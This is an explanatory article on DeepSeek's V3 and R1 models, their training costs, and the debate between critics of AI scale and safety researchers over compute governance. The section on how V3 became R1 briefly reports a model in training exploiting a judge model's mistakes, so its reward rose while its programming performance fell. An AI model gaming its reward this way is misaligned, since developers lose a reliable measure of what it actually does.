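# DeepSeek, efficient AI models and the dispute over scale and AI risk

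## What did each side believe about scale before 2025?

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released two language models, V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, that performed nearly as well as the leading American models. Its researchers said V3 cost around $6 million to train, a figure that others in the field disputed, according to the BBC's *Nvidia shares sink as Chinese AI app spooks markets*. On 27 January 2025, the share price of Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, fell 16.9%. McKenna (2025) put the loss in market value at about $600 billion in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*.

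DeepSeek's models arrived during an argument about scale, meaning the size of AI models and their computing budgets. Critics of scale, who include researchers, writers and campaign groups, hold that ever-larger models do harm and concentrate power, and that companies could choose not to build them. Many AI safety researchers, who study how powerful AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, hold that scale is what makes these systems powerful. Both groups published their reasoning before R1, so readers can check what each had grounds to expect.

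### The basic terms

Training a language model means feeding it text and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the model, until it predicts the next word well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) used an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4. One of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 30% of its peak speed, performs about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that speed, training GPT-4 would take one chip about 2,100 years, or 10,000 chips about eleven weeks. It would cost roughly $100 million at the paper's assumed rental price of $5.60 per chip-hour. The largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP since then, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence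 on AI risks, and the training compute of the biggest models has grown about fivefold a year.

Developers pay such sums because of scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how a model's performance improves as training compute and data grow. Performance is usually measured by loss, which is roughly how badly the model predicts the next word. Loss L falls with compute C along a power law, L ≈ a · C^(−α), where a and α are constants that researchers fit to the data and α is small. If α is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Optimists point to the continuing decline, while pessimists object that each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before. The law also covers only the loss. Sastry and colleagues note that a particular skill can appear suddenly, at a point that researchers cannot predict from the smooth curve.

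The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given time. In January 2025 it included OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 as a model on par with o1. R1 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters, run them and modify them, whereas users can reach o1 only through services that OpenAI controls. DeepSeek also released six small models distilled from R1. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring chips and large training runs, for example through the American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China.

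### The critics' theory: size is a choice

Complaints about the cost of large models go back at least to 2019, when *Green AI* called for researchers to value efficiency as well as accuracy. It acknowledged that extra resources still improved results, but with diminishing returns. Bender, Gebru and colleagues made the best-known version of this criticism in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). Language models had grown rapidly by then, from BERT's 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of training text in 2019 to Switch-C's 1.57 trillion parameters and 745 gigabytes in 2021.

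Bender and colleagues objected that training and running large models uses energy, while the people most exposed to climate change are among the least likely to benefit. They gave the example of the Maldives, where rising seas threaten residents and no comparable model existed for their language, Dhivehi. They also criticized datasets that nobody has documented and that are too large to document afterwards, a problem they called "documentation debt". One large web collection, for instance, left out every page containing any of about 400 listed words, most of them related to sex. The filter probably removed pornography, but it will also have removed pages by and for gay and transgender people, and hardly anyone can check what else it removed from a collection that large. They proposed budgeting for documentation first and collecting only as much text as the budget covers.

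They noted that models of the current type had kept improving with more parameters and more data. But they questioned whether higher test scores amounted to understanding language, and worried that pursuing those scores might be pulling research away from better methods. Their doubt proved a poor guide to what large models would be able to do. By July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI were solving five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Their points about energy and undocumented data don't depend on that doubt. For example, a very capable model can still have a training set that no one has read.

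In September 2024, four months before R1, *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2024) gave a fuller account of why models grow. It described scale as a self-reinforcing norm. A handful of benchmarks define progress, and larger models tend to win on them. Reviewers then ask for large-scale experiments, which university laboratories can't afford without help from industry. The companies that own the hardware benefit from this arrangement and have a strong incentive to maintain it.

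Varoquaux and colleagues accepted that scale is useful in some cases. Their technical claim was that its benefits run out, and they plotted performance against size or running time on six kinds of task to show the curves flattening. On the tables of figures that businesses typically hold, methods based on decision trees predict better than neural networks and run faster. In one study of epilepsy prediction, simple logistic regression did as well as deep learning. This is good evidence that many users are using larger models than they need. It is much weaker evidence about general-purpose systems, which were receiving most of the money, because they can do tasks that logistic regression cannot, such as writing software.

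Their evidence on concentrated power is stronger. An H100 chip cost up to $40,000, and by one estimate Meta spent $18 billion on such chips in 2024. Three large cloud companies supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised in 2023, and start-ups paid much of their funding, up to 80–90% in early rounds, back to cloud providers for computing. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) still makes this argument, describing the same loop in which compute yields better models, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more compute.

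In *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, Diaz and Madaio (2023) criticized the measurements behind scaling laws. They argued that larger datasets and user bases include more communities, some with conflicting values, and that no single score can capture what "better" means for all of them. On this view, a model's loss can fall while the model gets worse for some of its users.

### The safety theory: scale brings capability, and capability brings risk

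The companies building large models took the scaling laws to mean that larger training runs would keep producing better models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that AI gets "predictably better with scale", a line that Axios' *DeepSeek erodes AI industry's "size is everything" faith* later quoted as the industry's core belief. Many safety researchers accepted the same premise and were alarmed by it. If more compute reliably makes models more generally capable, and general capability includes the ability to help design a pathogen or work around human control, then the largest training runs should produce the first very dangerous systems. Only a few organisations can afford those runs, so governments have only a few places to look for such systems.

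Sastry and colleagues, a group with members at OpenAI, several universities and governance institutes, concluded that chips are easier to regulate than data, algorithms or finished models, which are information that people can copy at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Chips are physical objects, so their holders can keep other people from using them, and regulators can count them and calculate what they can do. A large training run needs thousands of chips in one place and uses enough electricity to be hard to hide. The supply chain is also extremely narrow. ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips.

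Chips looked like the one input that a government could control, and by 2024 both American and European rules used amounts of training compute to identify the models that needed scrutiny. Varoquaux and colleagues cited those rules as a symptom of the problem, because lawmakers had accepted the assumption that larger models are more powerful and more dangerous. The two theories conflict here, since the safety case for monitoring large training runs requires that assumption to be at least roughly true.

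Sastry and colleagues wrote that compute governance fits best where the risk comes from a small number of very compute-intensive general models, and they listed exceptions. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ operations to train, at most about a hundredth of GPT-4's total, and a biological model of that size could conceivably be dangerous. Others in the field had wider doubts. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (December 2024) called the reliance on large data centres the "Big Compute" paradigm and questioned whether governance could keep relying on it.

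### Two loose groupings

Many people hold parts of both views. Sastry and colleagues warned at length that compute governance could entrench powerful companies and authoritarian governments, a concern close to the critics' main one. Varoquaux and colleagues accepted that much more powerful AI might bring new risks, and argued that concentrated control would make those risks harder to check. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first International AI Safety Report, combines the two views by starting from the engineering discipline of system safety and treating the belief in scaling as a source of hazards.

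Some sceptics of scaling fit neither description. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) objects to the poor returns. Its author had never seen a documented scientific relationship as bad as the one between resources and accuracy in large models, and concluded that nobody will be able to afford brute scaling if it is the only way forward. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) draws on the history of machine translation, where each equal gain in quality required doubling the training data. Scaling prevailed there too, but the gap between rich and poor laboratories often proved temporary. Axios noted that doubts also spread within the industry during 2024, because some of the largest recent gains owed little to larger training runs. They came from models such as o1, which spend more computing time on each answer.

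### What each theory implied about a cheap, strong model

The critics' theory that size is largely a habit sustained by incentives suggests that a team with less hardware and a strong reason to economise should be able to match much more expensive models, and that the leaders' spending should buy them little lasting advantage. A cheap, strong model supports the theory, though less than it first appears to. Varoquaux and colleagues were recommending modest systems for specific purposes on widely available hardware, not a general-purpose chatbot to rival OpenAI's. Bender and colleagues had also cautioned that small models made by compressing large ones still depend on the data and computing power behind the original. By that standard, a cheap model that relied on an expensive one would be weak evidence that the expensive one was unnecessary.

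Among the critics, Varoquaux and colleagues also predicted that efficiency would trigger a rebound effect, known as the Jevons paradox, rather than shrink the industry. In this effect, a useful technology becomes cheaper to run and people use so much more of it that total consumption rises. Their example was AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that set off the current era of AI. It showed that a few graphics chips could compete with tens of thousands of ordinary processors, which might have opened the field to everyone, but developers bought more and more graphics chips. By this precedent, a cheap model in 2025 should have led to more spending on compute, and perhaps to no lasting gain for small developers.

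On the safety side, Sastry and colleagues had also predicted in writing that the compute needed for any fixed level of capability, such as GPT-4's, would fall over time, while the compute needed to reach the frontier would rise. The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites an estimate that algorithms became two to six times more efficient each year. At that rate, and with chip prices unchanged, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost between about $3 million and $25 million two years later. The $6 million that DeepSeek's researchers reported for V3 falls within that range, although a range that wide is easy to hit. The same reasoning was uncomfortable for Sastry and colleagues, because it meant that each year more developers could reach a given capability, including a dangerous one, with hardware too modest for regulators to notice.

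Both theories left room for a cheap, strong model, and neither gave any reason to expect total demand for computing to fall. They differ over whether spending more secures a lasting lead. If developers with small budgets catch up with the best models and keep pace, the critics are right that scale protects no one's lead. Sastry and colleagues expected a small number of developers to keep the most capable models for as long as scaling continued to bring gains. On their account, the largest spenders should adopt the same efficiencies and move ahead again, while followers reach the same capabilities later and at lower cost.

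## What did DeepSeek build, and what did it cost?

V3 is a conventional language model redesigned to need less computing for each word it reads or writes. R1 is V3 after further training to work through problems in steps. DeepSeek described both in detailed papers, so outsiders can redo most of the arithmetic behind the $6 million figure. The figure is credible as the cost of one training run, but DeepSeek spent far more than that to make the run possible.

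### How V3 saves computation

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A conventional model uses all its parameters for every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, according to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Engineers call this design a mixture of experts. In 58 of the model's 61 layers, each layer has 257 small blocks of parameters, called experts, in place of the usual single large block. One expert processes every token. The model scores the other 256 by how well they match the token, sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to higher scores.

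The arithmetic per token depends mostly on the number of parameters in use, so V3 does about an eighteenth as much as a conventional model with 671 billion parameters. The saving in arithmetic is smaller at equal performance, because a conventional model of that size would probably perform better than V3.

Mixtures of experts are hard to train. If most tokens go to a few experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek mainly relied on a small adjustable bonus in each expert's score. After every training step, the software lowered the bonus for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. The bonus affected only which experts received a token, not how much their outputs counted.

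The experts also sit on different chips, so data has to travel between them constantly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that delivering tokens to their experts could take more than 11 days of V3's 55-day main run. With the return trips and the rest of the training calculation included, communication alone could take longer than the whole run. To reduce these delays, DeepSeek's engineers sent each token to experts on at most four servers and scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data was in transit. This was especially important because they were using Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made to comply with American export rules, which computes as fast as the H100 but has slower connections to other chips.

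DeepSeek also reduced the memory V3 needs to generate text. A model uses information from every earlier token to produce the next one. To avoid recalculating that information each time, it stores two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, in the key-value cache. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) gives V3's dimensions, which determine the cache's size. V3 has 128 attention heads, the components that relate each token to earlier ones, and each uses keys and values of 128 numbers. A standard design would therefore store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 instead stores a compressed summary of 512 numbers, plus 64 that carry position information, and reconstructs the keys and values as needed. DeepSeek calls this multi-head latent attention.

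V3's cache is about 57 times smaller than the standard design's. At two bytes per number, a text of 128,000 tokens would fill about 9 gigabytes of memory instead of about 510. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the reduction at about 93%, or fifteenfold. The reduction depends on the comparison model, since many recent models already use smaller caches than the standard design.

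Latent attention mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run, but it requires extra arithmetic. Epoch AI estimated that attention takes as much computation as the rest of V3 once a text reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with around 50,000 for Meta's Llama 3 70B. Latent attention is still worthwhile for a company short of hardware, because its smaller cache lets each chip serve more users.

DeepSeek also did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers, where 16 bits had been common. In theory this doubles the speed of those calculations, and it reduces the memory they need. But it can also cause larger rounding errors. Eight bits cover a narrow range, so when a table of numbers shares one scale, a single very large value can leave the others too close to zero to be represented accurately. DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale, so that an outlier affects only its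 own group, and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. To test the method, it trained two smaller models in both formats on about a trillion tokens. The losses differed by less than 0.25%, which is within the normal variation between training runs.

Some of these techniques predated V3. DeepSeek had introduced latent attention with its V2 model in the spring of 2024, and Patel and colleagues noted that leading American laboratories had been training in 8 bits for some time. Together, though, the techniques gave V3 a clear advantage over at least one well-documented American model. By Epoch AI's estimate, Llama 3 70B used about twice as much training compute as V3 and scored well below it.

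### How V3 became R1

DeepSeek produced its reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method. The researchers began with V3-Base, the version of V3 trained only to predict text. They gave it problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic whose answers a computer can check, and asked it to write out its reasoning before answering. They rewarded it for correct answers and for following this format. They gave it no examples of human reasoning to imitate.

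For each question the model wrote 16 answers. The software then compared each answer's reward r with the rewards of the other answers to the same question:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like those with positive scores and less likely to write the others, with a limit on how much the model can change in each update. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict rewards. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization, uses the group's mean reward as its baseline, so it doesn't need this second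 model.

If all 16 answers are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. So the method works only on a base model that already solves hard problems some of the time. For this reason, Epoch AI judged that getting a strong, cheap base model such as V3 was most of the difficulty in making R1.

This first stage produced a model called R1-Zero. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also grew longer, and it increasingly went back over its work. Late in training, for example, it began to use the word "wait" much more often.

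The method works only on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, so DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training problems. The researchers also avoided using another model to judge the reasoning, because a model in training can learn to exploit its judge's mistakes. This happened when they used such a judge to reward helpfulness. The reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

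R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, the researchers first trained V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples and ran reinforcement learning again. They had the resulting model answer a large set of problems and kept about 600,000 correct solutions. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual answers and other general tasks, then trained the original V3-Base on the combined set. A final round of reinforcement learning rewarded helpful and harmless answers as well as correct ones.

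In DeepSeek's tests, R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics exam, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. R1 scored 71.5% against o1's 75.7% on GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science, and 30.1% against 47.0% on SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts. Epoch AI found that o1 scored higher on six of the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek reported scores for both models, and suspected that o1 was somewhat better overall because companies choose which results to publish. The claim that R1 matched o1 is therefore sound for mathematics and competitive programming, but weaker for general knowledge.

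### The bill for the training runs

DeepSeek reported its costs in chip-hours and priced each hour at $2, its assumed rental price for an H800. It released the figures for V3 in December 2024, but those for R1 only in September 2025, when Nature published a revised version of the R1 paper.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training run | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
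| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1's added training** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |
| **Both** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

Readers can check the largest item against the design of the model. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

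6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI puts the H800's peak speed at about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. Over 2.664 million GPU hours that comes to about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, so the run needed only 23% of the chips' theoretical capacity. That rate is ordinary, and Epoch AI concluded that the reported cost was, if anything, high for a model of this design. The 23% figure depends on the model's size, which anyone can check by downloading it, and on the number of training tokens, which outsiders can't verify.

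R1's added training was cheaper than outsiders had expected. Epoch AI had guessed about $1 million because it assumed that DeepSeek sampled many more answers at each step than it did. Patel and colleagues had argued that DeepSeek left R1's computing out of the original paper because the figure would have shown that it owned more chips than it had implied. But R1-Zero and R1 each used 512 chips for less than nine days, a quarter of the number of chips that DeepSeek had already reported using for V3. If the disclosure is accurate, the figures for the final runs would not have revealed any extra chips.

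### What the figures leave out

DeepSeek said in the V3 report that the $5.576 million total excludes earlier research and the trial runs it used to choose the model's architecture, algorithms and data. *How DeepSeek Did It* adds salaries, the cost of acquiring and labelling data, and failed runs to these exclusions. Bank of America called the number "misleading" because of such omissions, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. That criticism is harsh, because DeepSeek had disclosed most of the omissions in the sentence after the total.

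The $294,000 figure for R1 covers even less. It leaves out the cost of V3, the model R1 was built on, and of the experiments on a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model that gave the researchers the confidence to try the method at full size. It also excludes the labor of the people who rewrote and checked the training examples.

Research usually costs more than the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026) compared the two at three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of models it released. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

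If the published cost of V3 and R1 was a similar share of the full computing cost of developing them, the total would be between $26 million and $61 million. This range is rough, because it relies on only three companies and the estimates for each have wide margins of error. It still suggests that the full computing cost, which excludes salaries, was several times the published figure.

The $2 an hour is a notional rent for the hardware. As Data Center Dynamics pointed out, DeepSeek did not rent its servers. H100 chips cost up to $40,000 each at the time, so a company buying 2,048 of them for a run like V3's might pay as much as $80 million before it trained anything. It would still own the chips afterwards, so accountants would charge only part of that sum to one model. But a newcomer repeating DeepSeek's work would need either the money to buy a cluster or a cloud company willing to rent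 one out.

Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, with a further $944 million to operate them. They believed it had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100 and H800. DeepSeek has not confirmed these outside estimates, which also cover much more than V3. It shares the chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created it, and the two use them for trading, serving customers and research. The $1.6 billion is therefore not the price of V3, just as $5.6 million is not the price of building DeepSeek.

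Fortune (2025) reported that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, had told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which export controls barred it from buying. Patel and colleagues estimated the same total number of chips, but thought only about 10,000 were H100s and the rest were H800s and H20s, weaker versions that Nvidia had designed to be legal to sell in China.

### How the costs compare with those of American models

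A fair comparison uses each model's final training run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1, including the V3 run, and about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1, about ten times as much. The R1 estimate is based on published details, but Epoch AI calls its o1 estimate a "speculative guesstimate". That estimate assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and added relatively little training. OpenAI has not disclosed which base model it used or how much training it added.

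The best evidence on cost in dollars comes from a competitor. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had cost "a few $10M's" to train. He was in a position to know, though he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement, because his company makes a rival model and his essay argued for tighter limits on chip sales to China. If the true number was $30 million, V3's run cost a little under a fifth as much. Amodei also wrote that the American models V3 came close to were seven to ten months older, and that Sonnet remained much better at real-world programming.

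The cost gap between GPT-4 and V3 depends partly on the assumed rent for chips. Sastry and colleagues' estimate of $100 million for GPT-4 priced each chip-hour at $5.60, nearly three times DeepSeek's $2. At that rate, V3 would have cost about $15.6 million. GPT-4's estimated cost would then be six to seven times V3's instead of eighteen times, close to the ratio of the two models' training compute.

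These comparisons are rough but fairly consistent. DeepSeek's final training runs probably cost between a tenth and a fifth as much as those of the American models closest in ability. Amodei and others dispute whether this drop was any faster than the usual fall in costs.

DeepSeek charged customers $2.20 per million output tokens for R1 when OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. Epoch AI thought most of the difference came from OpenAI's high profit margins, and Patel and colleagues believed DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers. The price gap is therefore poor evidence of how much either company spent on training.

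### How one run became the price of the frontier

When DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, V3's cost had been public for a month, but investors had mostly ignored it. A week later DeepSeek's free assistant overtook ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store, and on Monday 27 January technology shares fell sharply. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest single-day loss for any company in Wall Street's history, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 3.1%.

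Investors feared that if a small Chinese company could match the best American models for a few million dollars, the industry would need far fewer chips than they had assumed. That reasoning combined the performance of R1, which had impressed people, with the $5.6 million cost of training V3. The NZ Herald, for example, reported that DeepSeek claimed to have trained R1 itself for $5.6 million in under two months. The error was small if we count only the final training runs, since R1 added only 5% to the cost of V3.

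The larger mistake was to compare the cost of one DeepSeek training run with everything American companies spend, including research, staff, data centres and serving hundreds of millions of users. Amodei objected to this comparison, writing that DeepSeek had not done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. Patel and colleagues likened it to treating the cost of one part on a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product.

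The same thing happened in September 2025 with a smaller number, when CTV News reported that DeepSeek had spent $294,000 on training R1, far below the figures for its American rivals. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* presented the sum as a rebuke to the industry's spending and compared it with Sam Altman's remark that training a foundation model had cost more than $100 million. Those numbers make R1 look at least 340 times cheaper, but adding the $6 million for the base model, which ITPro also mentioned, reduces the ratio to about 17. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* more usefully compared the combined cost of V3 and R1, roughly $6 million, with the tens of millions that rival models probably cost.

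## Why did critics of scale take the models as support?

Critics of scale took DeepSeek's models as evidence that strong models don't need budgets as large as those of American companies, and that a large budget doesn't give a company lasting protection from competitors. They also said that companies had chosen scale for commercial reasons and presented the choice as science. Many hoped that more efficient models would do less harm to the environment and to people living near data centres.

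These claims need different evidence. V3 and R1 are good evidence that a strong model can be fairly cheap, and partial evidence against moats. They show little about why companies chose scale, and they can't show whether efficiency reduces harm, because that depends on how much people go on to use AI.

### Karen Hao's argument

Karen Hao, a journalist who had covered AI for about seven years and was finishing a book about OpenAI, gave one of the fullest early versions of the case. She posted it as a thread on 27 January 2025, the day of the share sell-off, and expanded on it in an interview with Justin Hendrix, *DeepSeek Prompts a Rethink* (2025).

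Hao said the technical achievement did not surprise her, because someone was bound to remind the field that it had other options. In her account, AI researchers used to explore many kinds of neural network and algorithm, partly to get more out of limited computing. Then, within two to four years, nearly everyone settled on training ever larger transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) on enormous amounts of text. Hao called this approach a "dogma" that had spread because it looked profitable in the short term, and said no scientific finding required it.

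Hao also had an explanation for why the efficient model came from a Chinese company. Scaling is the easy path for companies with plenty of capital, but American export controls had closed it to Chinese ones. In May 2023 she had reported in the Wall Street Journal that Chinese researchers were combining different types of chip and working out how to train models across several sites, which American companies had no need to do. DeepSeek also gave its staff of about 150, many of them new graduates, unusual freedom to pursue their own ideas. The week before the sell-off, OpenAI and SoftBank had announced Stargate, a plan to put up to $500 billion into AI data centres. Hao thought that much money might hamper OpenAI by removing its need to be inventive.

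Hao argued that if scaling is optional, so is much of the damage that data centres do, such as drawing cooling water from the shrinking Colorado River. She wanted rules on training data and on the size, energy sources and water use of data centres, and she wanted companies to tell communities about planned sites instead of buying land through shell companies. The industry had long answered such proposals by warning that China would pull ahead. Hao said that argument had backfired, since a Chinese company had caught up while American companies went largely unregulated.

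Her point about constraints fits what DeepSeek's engineers did, such as designing V3's training around the slow connections between their H800 chips. But they still used the approach she was criticising, since V3 is a very large transformer trained on an enormous amount of text. DeepSeek found a cheaper way to scale, which is evidence that American companies could have economised, but not that a different kind of AI would have worked as well.

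### How large was the saving?

In her thread, Hao put DeepSeek's advantage at "1/50th of the resources". That figure is too low for final training runs. For it to be right, an American equivalent of V3 and R1 would have had to cost about $290 million, far more than the estimates for GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Fifty times R1's total training operations would be about 2 × 10²⁶, five times Epoch AI's rough estimate for o1. DeepSeek probably used between a tenth and a fifth of the resources, which means Hao overstated the saving by a factor of five to ten.

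In the interview she compared DeepSeek's $6 million with $10 billion for the leading American companies, a ratio of about 1 to 1,700. She made the same mistake as the investors, comparing the cost of one training run with something closer to a company's whole budget.

Other critics' figures varied widely. The technology newsletter Disconnect gave figures by which V3 cost about an eighteenth as much as GPT-4. In *Deep Impact*, published in Where's Your Ed At, the writer Ed Zitron called DeepSeek's models 30 times cheaper to run. That is close to the difference in price between R1 and o1, which may not match the difference in cost. Latitude Media, which covers the energy industry, quoted the analyst Azeem Azhar's estimate that R1 cost about a tenth as much as o1.

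Hao's argument doesn't depend on the 1/50 figure, because even a model that costs a fifth as much is a reason to ask what the rest of the money was for. But a larger saving is more surprising. If algorithms become two to six times more efficient each year, a tenfold saving takes between about 16 months and a little over three years, while a fiftyfold saving takes between two and almost six years. A fiftyfold saving would therefore have been much stronger evidence that American companies had missed something basic.

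### Is scale necessary for a strong model?

Several computer scientists who were not campaigning against large models also concluded that budgets mattered less than the industry had assumed. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI collected its faculty's reactions in *How Disruptive Is DeepSeek?* (2025). Yejin Choi, a professor of computer science, wrote that "the era of brute-force scale is coming to an end". Russ Altman, a bioengineer there, had expected universities to have to wait for cheaper chips to build serious AI systems, but now thought better software might let them start sooner.

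Choi's prediction is narrower than that quotation suggests. In the same sentence she expected developers to "continue scaling" through synthetic data, new training methods and new ways of running models. She was predicting that companies would change what they scale up and that ingenuity would matter more. Even so, the largest training runs have kept growing.

She also explained that a follower can spend less because, once OpenAI had released o1, other developers knew that a reasoning model of that quality was possible and would eventually match it. Christopher Manning, who studies language and computing at Stanford, similarly described R1 as a breakthrough in catching up, with no new capabilities. The two DeepSeek models therefore show that a developer can reach a known level of performance on a much smaller budget, but not that the same budget would have been enough to get there first.

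V3 was still a large model by ordinary standards, although its main training run took only about a sixth as many operations as GPT-4's is estimated to have taken. In the March 2025 revision of *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Varoquaux and colleagues called V3 "very large" and cited it as a sign that costs were becoming a pressing problem for the industry, not as an example of the modest, purpose-built systems they recommend. Most university laboratories still couldn't afford to train a model like V3, but they benefited immediately because DeepSeek had paid for the training and given away the result.

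### Is scale a moat?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, made the argument about moats most directly. In *The 8 things most people missed about DeepSeek* (2025), he wrote that all the companies use essentially the same methods and that "nobody has any obvious moat". He expected rivals to copy DeepSeek's techniques easily and price wars to follow. He thought the main losers would be companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose valuations assumed large future profits. Nvidia was in less danger, in his view, because developers would still need chips, though fewer of the most powerful ones.

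Marcus wrote that DeepSeek's R1 was cheaper to train than earlier models but no smarter, and that it was still expensive to run, especially when it reasoned at length. He thought that it brought nobody closer to artificial general intelligence, and that it was better to invest in new, more reliable techniques that competitors would find harder to copy.

Manning also thought the American companies did not have "some huge technical moat". He put their lead over Chinese developers at six months at most, and suspected that only OpenAI had any lead. He pointed out that DeepSeek had been publishing models and detailed papers for over a year, so people who followed open models had expected its progress.

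R1 shows that secrecy and high spending could not keep a capability exclusive for long. OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek matched it on mathematics about four months later. But one case doesn't show whether the leader will move ahead again, or whether followers will keep up as the largest budgets grow. A short lead may also be worth a lot of money if customers pay most for the best model.

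A company can also have a moat without a technical secret. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) is a report from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. Brennan and colleagues argued that start-ups can't reach a mass market without the infrastructure those companies own. They cited OpenAI's interest in buying the Chrome browser if an American court forced Google to sell it. Marcus expected cheap models to hurt the AI developers' finances, while Brennan and colleagues expected the companies that own cloud services and popular software to benefit whichever model wins. Both could be right, in which case cheap models would reduce profits from models without reducing the concentration of power that critics worry about.

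### Was scale a business choice?

*Artificial Power*, published in June 2025, also contains the most developed version of the claim that scale is a business choice. According to the report, developers noticed around 2012 that they could substantially improve existing algorithms by adding data and computing power. The large technology companies already controlled both, so they moved quickly to hire the available talent and build on their advantage. Brennan and colleagues wrote that the pursuit of scale "was a choice" and that benchmark results are a poor measure of a system's value to society. They cited R1 as a model on par with the leading American ones despite its far smaller scale, and objected that many American companies had responded by building even more.

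Their example of that response is weak. They wrote that OpenAI announced Stargate within weeks of the DeepSeek news, but the announcement came within days of R1's release and before the sell-off. OpenAI must have been preparing a plan of that size for much longer. The announcement shows that OpenAI was committed to scale, but not how it reacted to a cheaper rival.

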